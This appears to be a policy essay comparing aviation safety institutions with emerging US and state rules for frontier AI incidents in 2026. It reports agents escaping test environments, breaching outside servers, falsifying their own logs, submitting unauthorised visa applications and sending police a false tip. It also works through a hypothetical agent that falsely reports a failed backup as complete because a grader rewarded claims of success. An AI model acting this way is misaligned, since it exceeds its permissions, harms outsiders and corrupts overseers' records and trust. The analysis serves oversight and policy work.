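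In September Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework under which an independent body would license developers of advanced models. To get a licence, a developer would need a programme for reporting incidents. Aviation keeps licensing separate from the reporting of honest mistakes.

The accident board got much less attention. OODA Loop's *Is it Time for an “AI NTSB”?*, written after Altman's testimony, expressed surprise that the review-board model had "not gained much traction" and that people had rarely mentioned it in recent months. This was one publication's impression of a short period, and senators or witnesses may still have raised the NTSB. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's framework for AI legislation, which OODA Loop examined, had five headings (security, accountability, foundations, explanation and innovation), none of which was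 about investigating failures.

A likely reason is that there was little to investigate. ChatGPT was a few months old, and the worst dangers that witnesses described came from models nobody had built yet. Licensing can address such models in advance, which an accident board cannot do because it investigates accidents that have already happened. Boards have also been slow to win support in related fields. OODA Loop traced the first call for an NTSB for computer networks to 1991, 31 years before the CSRB began work. OODA Loop also suggested that the volunteer-run AI Incident Database might grow into a self-governing review board for AI, but the database collects press reports and has no way to obtain a company's records.

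President Biden adopted part of the reporting idea in October 2023, when he ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

### Voluntary review and a sudden grounding

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, Trump signed an executive order that called on major developers to submit new models for government review up to 30 days before release. The order gave the government 60 days to finish a framework for these reviews, according to TechCentral.ie. Like type certification, the review would come before release, but the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Developers could decline to take part, and those that did take part didn't need approval to release their models.

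The 1 August deadline passed without a public announcement. A White House official said the framework was finished and talks with industry were under way, but the administration did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported that critics thought the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. Their concern is reasonable, because any company can read the FAA's certification standards before designing an aircraft, but a small AI developer outside the White House talks could not know what the government would test. In November The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release details.

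The government also showed that it was willing to compel an AI company to act. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It let them return on 1 July. Insurance Journal (2026) called the action the most significant government incursion into an AI company's operations so far.

The aviation equivalent is grounding a fleet, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX. The FAA has a legal duty to judge whether an aircraft is safe and public standards for doing so. Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and they include no test for when an AI model is safe enough to return to customers. The government could use them only because the models had foreign users. A dangerous model that a company used only inside its American offices would be much harder to restrict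 this way.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, described the result as a "de facto AI model licensing system". It wanted Congress to preserve the power to restrict a model by writing it into law as a temporary power, with mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards are close to the protection against arbitrary decisions that Amodei had asked for when he proposed an agency like the FAA. Officials have not published any reasoning that connects the June controls with his proposal.

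### Twenty visa applications

After the summer's incidents, the White House first obtained promises from AI companies. In late September Trump announced an accord on "super intelligence", his administration's term for advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia signed it, agreeing to layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

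The task force's first case came within days. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found and used the real form on the State Department's website. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said nobody had hacked its systems. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide in July. Anthropic discovered the tip in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained about the delay.

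Anthropic reported the visa applications to the State Department on 8 October. The next day, the task force's leaders demanded that all AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm and prevent a repeat. They wrote that this process "is not optional". Axios printed the full statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The statement cites national security, government integrity and public trust, and does not mention aviation. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) called the demand a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

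Other cases help explain the emphasis on speed. OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the Wall Street Journal asked. Fischer and Presta (2026), who describe both cases in *AI Goes Off Script*, found that no federal law clearly requires a company to report such breakouts and that no breakout so far had clearly met the thresholds in state law.

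The task force's demand therefore had no obvious legal force. Curi and colleagues noted that it specified no penalty or means of enforcement. It also did not define an incident. Federal rules list the events that an airline must report to the NTSB at once, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls, so an airline's staff know when to call. An AI company reading the October statement could not tell whether to report every unwanted action by a model or only those that affected outsiders.

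The task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and gave itself 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The members agreed to commission a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under-secretary for research and engineering and one of the task force's vice-chairs, to build a reporting system. The system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards) and other problems.

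### Voluntary practices from three agencies

The missing definition arrived the next day, in a separate document. NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train and test advanced agents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, sets out their two main definitions:

- A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, and these compromise the rules or security measures meant to limit its task or keep people in charge.
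- A control near miss is an event that fell short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

An event can count as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company. The definition excludes cases in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving, because the attacker is then the main cause. It almost certainly covers the Hugging Face breach, which California's officials had decided fell below their threshold. Hoefer thinks it fits the visa applications. An agent that nearly escaped its test environment would probably count as a near miss too.

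The agencies also ask developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause and strengthen the controls before restarting the system. These requests address problems like the falsified logs and data gaps that METR's team found after the breach. The practices also describe channels for developers to share their findings with the three agencies.

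Much of this matches GovAI's September recommendations, except that GovAI wanted legal duties and independent investigators. Under the practices, a developer investigates itself and decides whether to tell anyone. Hoefer doesn't describe any reward for developers who report, comparable to the FAA's waiver for pilots.

The documents suggest that the three agencies drew more directly on computer security than on aviation, although near misses and root causes are central to aviation safety. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's "existing incident response doctrine". Raunak and Cihon (2026) quoted that instruction in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation given in May, two months before the Hugging Face breach. Incident response is the routine that computer security teams follow when someone attacks a network. They contain the damage, restore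 the system and write up what happened. Security specialists have borrowed some of their ideas from aviation, so aviation may have influenced the agencies indirectly.

The choice of model affects who learns from a failure. Incident response mainly serves the organisation that had the incident, whereas the NTSB publishes its evidence so that every airline flying the same aircraft can learn from the investigation. A developer that follows the practices may fix its own test environment while its competitors go on making the same mistake, unless one of the three agencies passes the lesson on.

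### Reporting to a security official

Michael's job is to build the reporting system, and nobody has announced that reports will go to him personally. The voluntary practices list NIST, the NSA and CISA as recipients. But the NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a company would have to assume that its report could reach officials who have power over it.

Michael has openly promised to use export controls and other executive tools against companies that do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Companies have reason to believe him after what happened to Anthropic in June. The threat may work well for getting them to report serious incidents that are likely to come out anyway, because a company caught hiding one could lose its foreign sales.

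Minor incidents and near misses are different because outsiders seldom learn of them. An engineer who finds that an agent nearly escaped a test may not want to report it to an office that could restrict the company's products, just as pilots were reluctant to report to the FAA. The October statement made reporting even riskier by telling companies to cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what a company knew and when, which helps engineers elsewhere but also prosecutors and people suing the company.

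Sending reports to security officials has advantages. If agents are attacking a hospital or a power company, warning the target and stopping the attack must come first, and the NSA and CISA can do that much better than an accident board. They can also protect details that would help other attackers. Even ASRS, though confidential, can pass urgent hazards to people able to act on them.

The problem arises after the emergency, when other developers need to know what went wrong, because security agencies often classify such information. It is unclear whether the task force will do so, since it told Anthropic to be fully open with the public as well as the affected organisations. But nobody has promised to publish the reports that come through the new system, whereas ASRS and the NTSB routinely publish their lessons.

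The Defense Department is also a customer of several AI developers. If an agent goes wrong in a military system, the department's officials may be examining their own decisions about how to use it, much as the Transportation Department once did after crashes. The government's technical experts on AI may not be independent either. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the Commerce Department's AI centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and said this raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

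The task force moved towards safe harbour in November. At a meeting on the 12th, its members discussed how operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Michael also described progress on national standards for developers' incident reports, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The task force then urged federal agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith.

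Accounts differ on who would benefit from the flexibility. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes it as help for companies hit by AI-driven attacks. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website, says it covers AI companies that report their own incidents. The first account is more likely to be right because it fits what officials said about the meeting. If so, the flexibility would protect a bank that an AI agent had broken into but not the agent's developer, whereas aviation gives its waiver to the person who made the mistake.

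The plan is also only advice to other agencies. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that officials had discussed possible approaches but had not adopted a rule or a new legal protection. An existing protection, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, shields companies from some lawsuits when they exchange information about threats, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

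### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress responded to the summer's incidents with letters and bills. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, signed a letter asking OpenAI how the models had got around the safeguards and why the company had not noticed sooner. Accident investigators would ask the same questions, but the announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026), requests only a briefing and does not mention aviation.

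*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) also bases its case for legislation on the incidents, which it calls "warning shots". It summarises three House bills without mentioning the NTSB or the FAA. Two senators' offices and a think tank might have had aviation in mind when they worked on other bills, but a bill's similarities to an aviation agency are weak evidence of that, since drug and nuclear regulators also approve products and collect reports.

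The table compares the main provisions of five bills with aviation. It gives the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| Bill | Closest aviation function | Main provisions | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Grounding | Developers must be able to slow, suspend or shut down a model | Certification, incident reporting and investigation |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Compulsory reporting | Developers report dangerous capabilities, breaches and safety incidents within seven days | Certification, grounding and investigation |
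| FRONTIER Act | Compulsory reporting and grounding | Reports within 72 hours, outside audits and emergency suspension of a model | Approval before release, and an investigator with subpoena power |
| MONITOR Act | Certification | Government approval before release of an advanced model | A separate accident board |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Continuing inspection and grounding | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and limits on how fast capabilities grow | A separate accident board |

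The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, addresses a problem that aviation rarely has. The FAA can ground an aircraft by telling the airline to leave it parked, but an AI developer may have thousands of copies of a model running at once, some in customers' systems, and can't carry out an order to stop them unless it has built a way to do so. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about the most serious incidents within 48 hours.

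Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI confirmed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill's core came from a discussion draft seven weeks older, so the breach did not inspire it. But the bill cut the time allowed for reporting an incident from the draft's 15 days to 72 hours. The breach may have persuaded the sponsors to shorten the deadline, or they may have followed New York, whose law also allows 72 hours.

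The bill's reporting duty is much broader than California's. A developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face breach would almost certainly have qualified. The Commerce Department would have received a report within three days, but the report would have had to give only the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use. The bill gives officials no power to demand documents or testimony, so they would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to tell them, as METR's team did.

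The bill's grounding power is stronger. The commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use for 45 days, and for 90 days under a final order, after finding in writing that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would get a rapid hearing, at which the government would have to prove its case. Disobeying the order could cost the company $10 million a day. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of catastrophic risk. That would prevent a repeat of the June export controls on those grounds, which may have been the sponsors' intent.

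The commerce secretary would appoint the official in charge, a new under-secretary, who would need no Senate confirmation and have no fixed term. NTSB members, by contrast, need Senate confirmation and serve fixed terms. A secretary who disliked a finding could replace the under-secretary immediately. The bill also provides no money for the office.

The two newest proposals go further towards licensing. According to Transformer, a publication on AI policy, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is the main feature of type certification. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would give a victim like Hugging Face a much clearer claim.

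The draft would also let the government limit how quickly AI capabilities grow, a power with no counterpart in aviation. The FAA decides whether a new aircraft is safe enough, regardless of how much it improves on the last one. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, so developers could replace their frontier models several times before the first evaluator arrived.

In early December Transformer reported that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act would all create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. None of them is law. Congress has concentrated on the FAA's functions and on compulsory reporting, while the NTSB's role appears mainly in the two review-board bills of November. The lack of a review board would matter most if Congress passed the MONITOR Act, because the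 regulator might have to investigate its own approvals.

Licensing may also be more than the summer's incidents call for. *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time* (Thallam, 2026) argues that the incidents happened because the test environments were faulty, not because the models outsmarted the people running them, and that years-old security standards would have prevented the failures. Thallam thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting system in response. The argument about faulty environments fits Anthropic's misconfigured networks well. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI's agents found and used a previously unknown software flaw, although better isolation might still have contained them.

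The White House may still let the industry write its own rules. Clayton may permit AI companies to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). The accord has only six signatories, so such a body would be far smaller than FINRA.

### Utah's sandbox

The states have mostly taken up incident reporting, through laws in California, New York and Illinois. The clearest use of aviation in a plan for a state government is in Utah, where Michelle Sipics, an outside adviser and Aspen Policy Academy fellow, designed an investigation process for the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. She told StateScoop that she had modeled it on aviation and health care, where investigators look for root causes and leave enforcement to others (*Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents,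 and investigate?*).

The office runs a regulatory sandbox, where companies can test AI products with exemptions from some state rules while officials watch. Sipics argued that the office had no clear process for responding when one of these products caused harm. Under her plan, officials, the developer and industry experts would investigate together, much as the NTSB works with the parties to a crash investigation. Companies in the sandbox would sign a pledge to publish the findings, which StateScoop compares to the NTSB's reports.

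A company's prescription-renewal program in the sandbox might, for example, renew a drug that is dangerous in combination with another the patient takes. The investigators would check whether the program had the patient's full list of medicines, whether the company had tested it for that combination and whether a pharmacist could have caught the mistake. Once the company published the findings, a competitor could test its own program for the same fault. Without the pledge, the company might settle with the patient without telling anyone else.

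A company that wants an exemption from Utah's rules through the sandbox needs the state's consent, so Utah could make the pledge a condition of entry and end the exemption if the company broke it. OpenAI, by contrast, could set the terms of METR's investigation because it had no obligation to allow one. The sandbox would give companies a stronger incentive than the federal practices do, without requiring a new law on frontier models.

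The plan falls short of the NTSB model in two ways. The company would publish the findings, whereas the NTSB publishes its own reports and keeps manufacturers out of the analysis. A pledge should therefore let the state release the findings if the company leaves out something important. The plan also defines an incident as direct harm, so it would exclude near misses, such as the prescription that a pharmacist stopped in time.

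Utah's process would also have limited reach, because it would cover only companies that chose to enter the sandbox. It would not apply to a frontier developer's internal tests in California. StateScoop reported the framework as a proposal and did not say that Utah had adopted it. Sipics hoped other governments would copy the approach once they saw it work, but said a federal version was still "a ways off".

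## Where the comparison fails for general-purpose AI that keeps changing

Aviation's methods suit Utah's plan because a prescription-renewal program does one job, for a company the state has already admitted to its sandbox. A frontier model does thousands of jobs for customers its developer may know little about, and the developer replaces it within months. Aviation's methods depend on six conditions, and frontier AI meets some much better than others.

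### A design that stays the same

In January 2024 a panel covering an unused doorway blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. John Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, found it ominous that such a simple and preventable error could endanger a flight. Nobody died, and within a day the FAA had grounded 171 aircraft with the same kind of panel. Airlines soon found loose bolts on some of them. After one failure, inspectors knew where to look on every similar aircraft, most of which had decades of service left.

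While a model is on sale, it can meet this condition better than an airliner does, because every copy of a version has identical weights and none of them wears out. A fault in one copy is therefore in all of them. But developers soon replace versions, and much of the system around the weights can change while a version is still on sale. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) contrasts aircraft software, which manufacturers freeze after certification, with AI systems that keep changing through retraining, new data and access to more tools. The business that runs a system may not control the updates. For example, a developer could change the model behind a bank's help desk without telling the bank first.

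Defenders of the comparison can answer that developers carry a lot over from one model to the next, including training data, test environments and working habits. A finding about one model's weights loses most of its value when the developer retires the model, but a finding about a network that let agents reach the internet stays useful until someone rebuilds it. This answer is good for containment failures but weaker for strange behaviour, which may disappear in the next version or come back in the one after for reasons nobody can trace.

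### A defined use

A certified airliner comes with a flight manual that limits its weight, speed and altitude, and pilots must obey it. After a crash, investigators can therefore check whether the crew stayed within these limits. They look harder at the design if the crew did, and at training and supervision if not.

General-purpose AI has no such manual, because people put it to uses that its developer did not specify. Even a manual would not deal with the worst risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) points out that most high-risk AI is dangerous because of a specific deployment, whereas the most capable general-purpose models can be dangerous because of their underlying abilities, whatever their intended use. A model sold for office work may also be able to help someone attack a power company. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues add in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that many risks depend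 heavily on context and may become apparent only after release, so earlier tests will miss some of them.

Still, many AI accidents will happen while a model is doing a particular job, and the business using it can write down the limits of that job. A hospital could specify that its model drafts discharge letters for adult patients and that a doctor signs each one. An investigator could judge a failure against that description, and a health regulator could enforce it. These limits would cover much of the harm from ordinary use, but an attacker would ignore them.

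### A distinct event

US regulations define an aircraft accident as an event involving death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft that takes place between the time someone boards intending to fly and the time everyone has got off. With this definition, investigators can identify when the event began and ended and which operator to contact.

The Hugging Face breach had no agreed start date, and even OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. Some harms have no specific date. If a chatbot gave a million people slightly wrong advice about drug doses, some would fall ill, but no single conversation would look like an accident, and their doctors would have no reason to connect the cases.

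Drug regulators have long dealt with diffuse harm by collecting reports of adverse events and looking for drugs that produce more of them than expected. Gailmard and colleagues want a similar system for AI, citing the long use of such systems in healthcare and transport. It would help with diffuse harm, but it differs from crash investigation because it can show that a product is hurting people long before anyone knows why.

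When an AI agent breaks into a server or sends the police a false tip, the incident has a date and an identifiable victim. A board modeled on the NTSB could investigate those cases and leave diffuse harms to a health or consumer agency with good statisticians.

### Evidence that survives

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own logs. Engineers can largely prevent this by denying the agents access to the recorder. Soudain's *Concept Paper*, guidance on machine learning that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued in 2024, already treats data recording as part of assuring an AI system, both for monitoring the system in service and for supporting accident investigations.

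Even with a perfect log, investigators may not be able to reproduce the failure. Language models usually generate each word partly at random, so a fixed model may give different outputs for identical inputs, as *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) notes. An investigator therefore learns very little from a single rerun that produces a harmless answer.

The remedy is to rerun the agent many times. If an agent goes wrong in 2 per cent of runs, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the fault won't appear in ten reruns, but only about a 5 per cent chance that it won't appear in 150, which is still an inexpensive number to run.

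Investigating an AI incident does require the model, though. Investigators can keep an aircraft's wreckage for years, but a developer may delete a retired model or restrict access to it, as OpenAI did with the main model involved in its breach. A duty to preserve evidence should therefore cover the weights, along with the instructions and tools the agent had at the time. AI meets this requirement poorly today, but developers could fix most of the problem at modest cost.

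### Accidents that are frequent and limited

Commercial aviation had 51 fatal crashes in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown (Downer 2017, *Book Review*). A modern airliner flies a million miles in less than a year. Downer attributes the long decline in risk since then to managers, operators and engineers who methodically analyzed their errors and learned from them. They had many errors to study, and no single crash was bad enough to make the public give up flying.

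Testing could not have replaced that experience. Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* that even the most rigorous assessment of a complex technology can contain undetectable errors, because tests and models have inherent limits. If he is right, engineers get from good to excellent reliability partly by learning from accidents. Copying that method would be alarming if the worst accident might kill thousands of people.

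Aviation accidents also tend to come one at a time. More than four months passed between the two 737 MAX crashes, and regulators could have used that time to ground the fleet. A faulty update to a popular AI model can reach all its users on the same day.

The usual answer is to learn from near misses, and nuclear power provides some support for this. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute to share lessons from minor failures because they could not risk another major one. But a near miss is informative only if it has the same cause as the disaster it resembles. The United and TWA crews of 1974 made the same mistake on the same approach. Likewise, an AI agent that escapes through a badly configured network and does nothing has exposed a gap that a more destructive agent could use.

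Developers can learn a lot from near misses about losing control of agents, but much less about weapons. When a chatbot invents a legal citation, for example, they learn almost nothing about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. For weapons, Amodei's comparison with nuclear material seems closer than the one with aircraft.

### People who can act on a finding

When the FAA issues an airworthiness directive, it knows who has to comply, because every civil aircraft in the United States has a registered owner. A licensed mechanic normally signs for the work. Corrections can work even better for frontier AI while the model stays on its developer's computers, because the developer can fix a fault for all its customers in an afternoon.

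If the developer publishes the weights, it loses that advantage completely. Anyone can download them, alter them and pass them on, and no register shows who has a copy. Log4j is the nearest precedent, since the CSRB expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for years after the fix. Open models pose a harder problem because the organisations that used Log4j wanted the fix, while someone who has deliberately removed a model's safeguards does not want them restored.

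Investigators could still reach many of the others. Most people get open models from a few hosting sites, which could post warnings and stop offering a faulty version. Many run the models on rented computers, whose owners could pass a warning on. The Linux Foundation has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), mainly for security incidents. *SAFE for Whom*, a CircleID article by a pilot who has used ASRS, argues that the comparison is sound because businesses that run AI need somewhere to share failures as much as its developers do.

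These channels would help people who want to use a model safely. But to be fully effective against people who don't, a finding must come before the developer publishes the weights. A serious fault found later may be impossible to correct, which is a good reason to require more testing before an open release than before one the developer can withdraw.

### A fault in a retired model

Suppose a developer releases model A in January and replaces it with model B in June. In September, an accident board reports on a hospital that lost a week of patient records. An agent running on A had tried to back them up, but the storage system rejected the request and the agent marked the job as done anyway.

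The board reruns the case and finds that A does this in about 2 per cent of refused backups. It traces the behaviour to training exercises in which an automatic grader gave full marks whenever the agent's final note reported success. (A real board might not manage this, since Anthropic could not find a single root cause for its own incidents.) The developer trained B from scratch, so B's weights differ from A's, but the training exercises were the same.

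If the fault were in an aircraft, the board would recommend that the FAA order an inspection of every aircraft of that type. In this case, the developer has already withdrawn the AI model, and nobody knows whether its successor has the same fault. The board can still make useful recommendations, but it has to send different ones to different people and admit that some rest on much weaker evidence.

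| Recipient | What the board can recommend | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customers who used A between January and June | Check every backup the agent reported as complete | Strong, because the board measured the fault in A |
| Anyone still running A or a modified copy | Have a separate program confirm each backup | Strong for A, weaker for modified copies |
| The developer | Run B through the same case at least 150 times, and correct the grader before training another model | Good reason for suspicion, but no proof about B |
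| Other developers | Run the published test, and look for graders that reward an unchecked report of success | A lead worth following |
| Lawmakers or a regulator | Require developers to keep retired models, and records of what each new model shares with the last | Strong, because the investigation depended on both |

The most urgent recommendation concerns failures that have already happened, because withdrawing A did not help a clinic whose backups failed in April but have not yet been needed. The developer can contact its own customers, but if it also published A's weights, neither it nor the board can find everyone who downloaded them.

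AI models that share training exercises are more like parts made from the same batch of metal than parts built to the same design. In 1989, an engine disk on United Airlines Flight 232 broke apart, and the aircraft crashed at Sioux City, Iowa. Investigators found a flaw in the disk's titanium, and engineers looked for other disks made from the same batch. They could do this because manufacturers keep records linking parts to the metal they came from. An AI accident board would need similar records linking training exercises to models.

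If the fault does not appear in 150 reruns on B, the board can be fairly confident that B's failure rate is below 2 per cent, but it cannot rule out a lower rate. The board also has to work quickly, because an inquiry as long as the NTSB's would probably outlast B as well. The NTSB sometimes issues recommendations before its final report, as it did after TWA 800. An AI board would have to do that routinely, sending developers a test for the fault as soon as it could describe one and explaining the fault fully later.

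### How the FAA treats machine learning

Aircraft manufacturers want to use machine learning too, so aviation's own regulators have had to decide what to do with systems that learn. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, admits that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, which is hard to do for a trained neural network. The FAA's response begins with a distinction between two kinds of system:

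- Learned AI has finished training before it enters service and stays fixed in use. The manufacturer can show that it is safe as part of the normal design process, but has to do so again for every new version.
- Learning AI goes on changing in operation. Nobody can approve each version, so the manufacturer would have to show that the learning process itself is safe. The FAA gives this a lower priority and expected in 2024 that it would need more than three years of basic research.

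Most frontier models are closer to what the FAA calls learned AI, because their weights usually stay fixed between updates. They change mainly when developers replace them. The FAA notes that the need to assure each update limits how often an aviation manufacturer can issue one, whereas AI developers mostly fit their safety tests around the release schedule. But the FAA also describes learned AI as deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. A language model that chooses words partly at random does not fit that description. An agent may also act differently next week because it has saved notes or gained a new tool, even if its weights have not changed.

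The FAA agrees on requirements for such systems with each manufacturer, project by project, rather than writing one rule for all of them. It plans to turn these requirements into general guidance as experience accumulates. It wants companies to start where failure matters least, such as in experimental aircraft, small drones and functions whose failure would have only minor effects. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

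Machine learning has already helped produce ACAS X, a newer standard for the equipment that warns pilots of an imminent collision. The task is extremely narrow, since the equipment takes a few measurements of nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb, descend or stay level.

The FAA and NASA are also exploring a way to argue that software is safe without tracing each part to a requirement. The manufacturer would have to show that the specification describes what people want (intent), that the system does what the specification describes (correctness), and that anything else in the system is harmless (innocuity).

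The FAA considers the largest challenge for AI to be innocuity, which means that anything a system can do beyond its intended job must be harmless. A network that only recognises runways has little else in it to worry about. If an airline used a general-purpose model to summarise maintenance records, almost everything the model could do, from writing code to imitating an engineer, would be irrelevant to the job, and the airline would have to show that all of it was harmless. It would be easier to use ordinary software to strictly limit what could go into and come out of the model.

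The FAA is studying a similar arrangement for aircraft, in which a monitor checks a learned system's output and switches to a simpler backup if the output goes outside set limits. The agency also asks why engineers wouldn't use the backup all the time if they can guarantee that it is safe. The learned system may perform better, but to rely on this arrangement the manufacturer has to show that the monitor will always detect a problem in time. A chatbot or an agent usually has no simple backup except to stop.

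In 2020, Mark Roboff, then chair of a joint American and European committee on standards for AI in aviation, proposed a different approach in Aviation Week's *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*. He suggested certifying AI roughly as examiners certify pilots. Pilots go to flight school and then take a check ride, a practical test with an examiner, without anyone inspecting their brain activity. For AI, the equivalents would be representative training data and demanding simulations.

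The idea is attractive for general-purpose models because they, like pilots, have no blueprint to inspect, but a short test may reveal less about a model than about a pilot. An examiner can learn a lot from a short flight because people tend to fail in familiar ways. A model that answers a hundred difficult questions correctly may still fail an easy one that any human candidate would get right. The FAA warns against treating AI as human partly because its malfunctions are "notably different" from a person's, and partly because doing so blurs who is responsible.

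Roboff's committee hoped to have an accepted way to certify such systems by autumn 2022. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* gives a target of December 2026 for the resulting standard, known in Europe as ED-324. Developers have replaced their frontier models many times since 2022, so an AI agency that waited for this kind of consensus would be writing rules for products long out of use.

### Europe's limits on use

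EASA has published more detailed guidance than the FAA. It sorts systems into four levels by their relationship with the people using them, from background analysis with no link to a decision (Level 0) to operations with little or no human intervention (Level 3). In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested questions for an authority to ask a manufacturer early on, including what the system should not be used for. A general-purpose developer would struggle to offer more than a list of prohibited uses, which is much less informative than a description of one permitted use.

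In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications to bring aviation into line with the EU's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or work under their supervision. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, on a website for drone pilots, they exclude systems that keep learning in service and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA (2026) then released a non-binding concept paper for comment in June, extending its guidance to Level 3 and to reinforcement learning, which developers also use to train AI agents.

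Engineers cannot trace a neural network's output to a written requirement, so EASA proposes that the manufacturer instead declare the conditions the system can handle and show that it works within them. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), mefby's blog summary of EASA's concept paper, explains that the paper covers only systems built for specific jobs in defined contexts. EASA places artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do almost anything, outside "the boundaries of what can presently be certified". It does allow language models, but strictly limits how critical their function may be. An airline might therefore get approval to sort maintenance reports with a language model long before anyone approved the same model to fly the aircraft.

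EASA would also allow an assurance requirement one level lower for a system that clearly makes flying safer overall, but never where failure would be catastrophic. An AI regulator could use a similar rule to answer the complaint that officials ignore the people a delayed product would have helped.

### What narrow approval implies for AI

A lack of legal power does not explain the regulators' caution. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) examined the FAA's powers over AI in air traffic control and on board aircraft in a CSET study, *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*. They concluded that the agency probably needed no new authority over onboard systems, because it already certifies aircraft and licenses pilots whatever technology is involved. But its software rules call for "repeatable and deterministic results", complete tracing of requirements and comprehensive testing of typical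 inputs, which are hard to apply to AI. Its certification practices also did not cover the quality of training data, and the agency did not appear to employ the experts it would need to change them.

The FAA had the power to approve or reject any aircraft and decades of practice using that power, but no settled way to certify a neural network for a critical job. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report on research done between 2021 and 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. A new AI agency with the FAA's powers would face the same problem with far more complicated systems and none of the FAA's experience.

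Corrigan and colleagues prefer to have existing agencies govern AI in their own industries, at least in the near term, because they think it is easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that uses it. This makes good sense for a model with a defined job in a cockpit or a hospital. But they concede that some chatbots may not fall neatly under any agency, and they don't rule out new powers to cover them. An agent that escapes during a developer's tests may not fall neatly under any agency either, because it isn't yet working in any industry.

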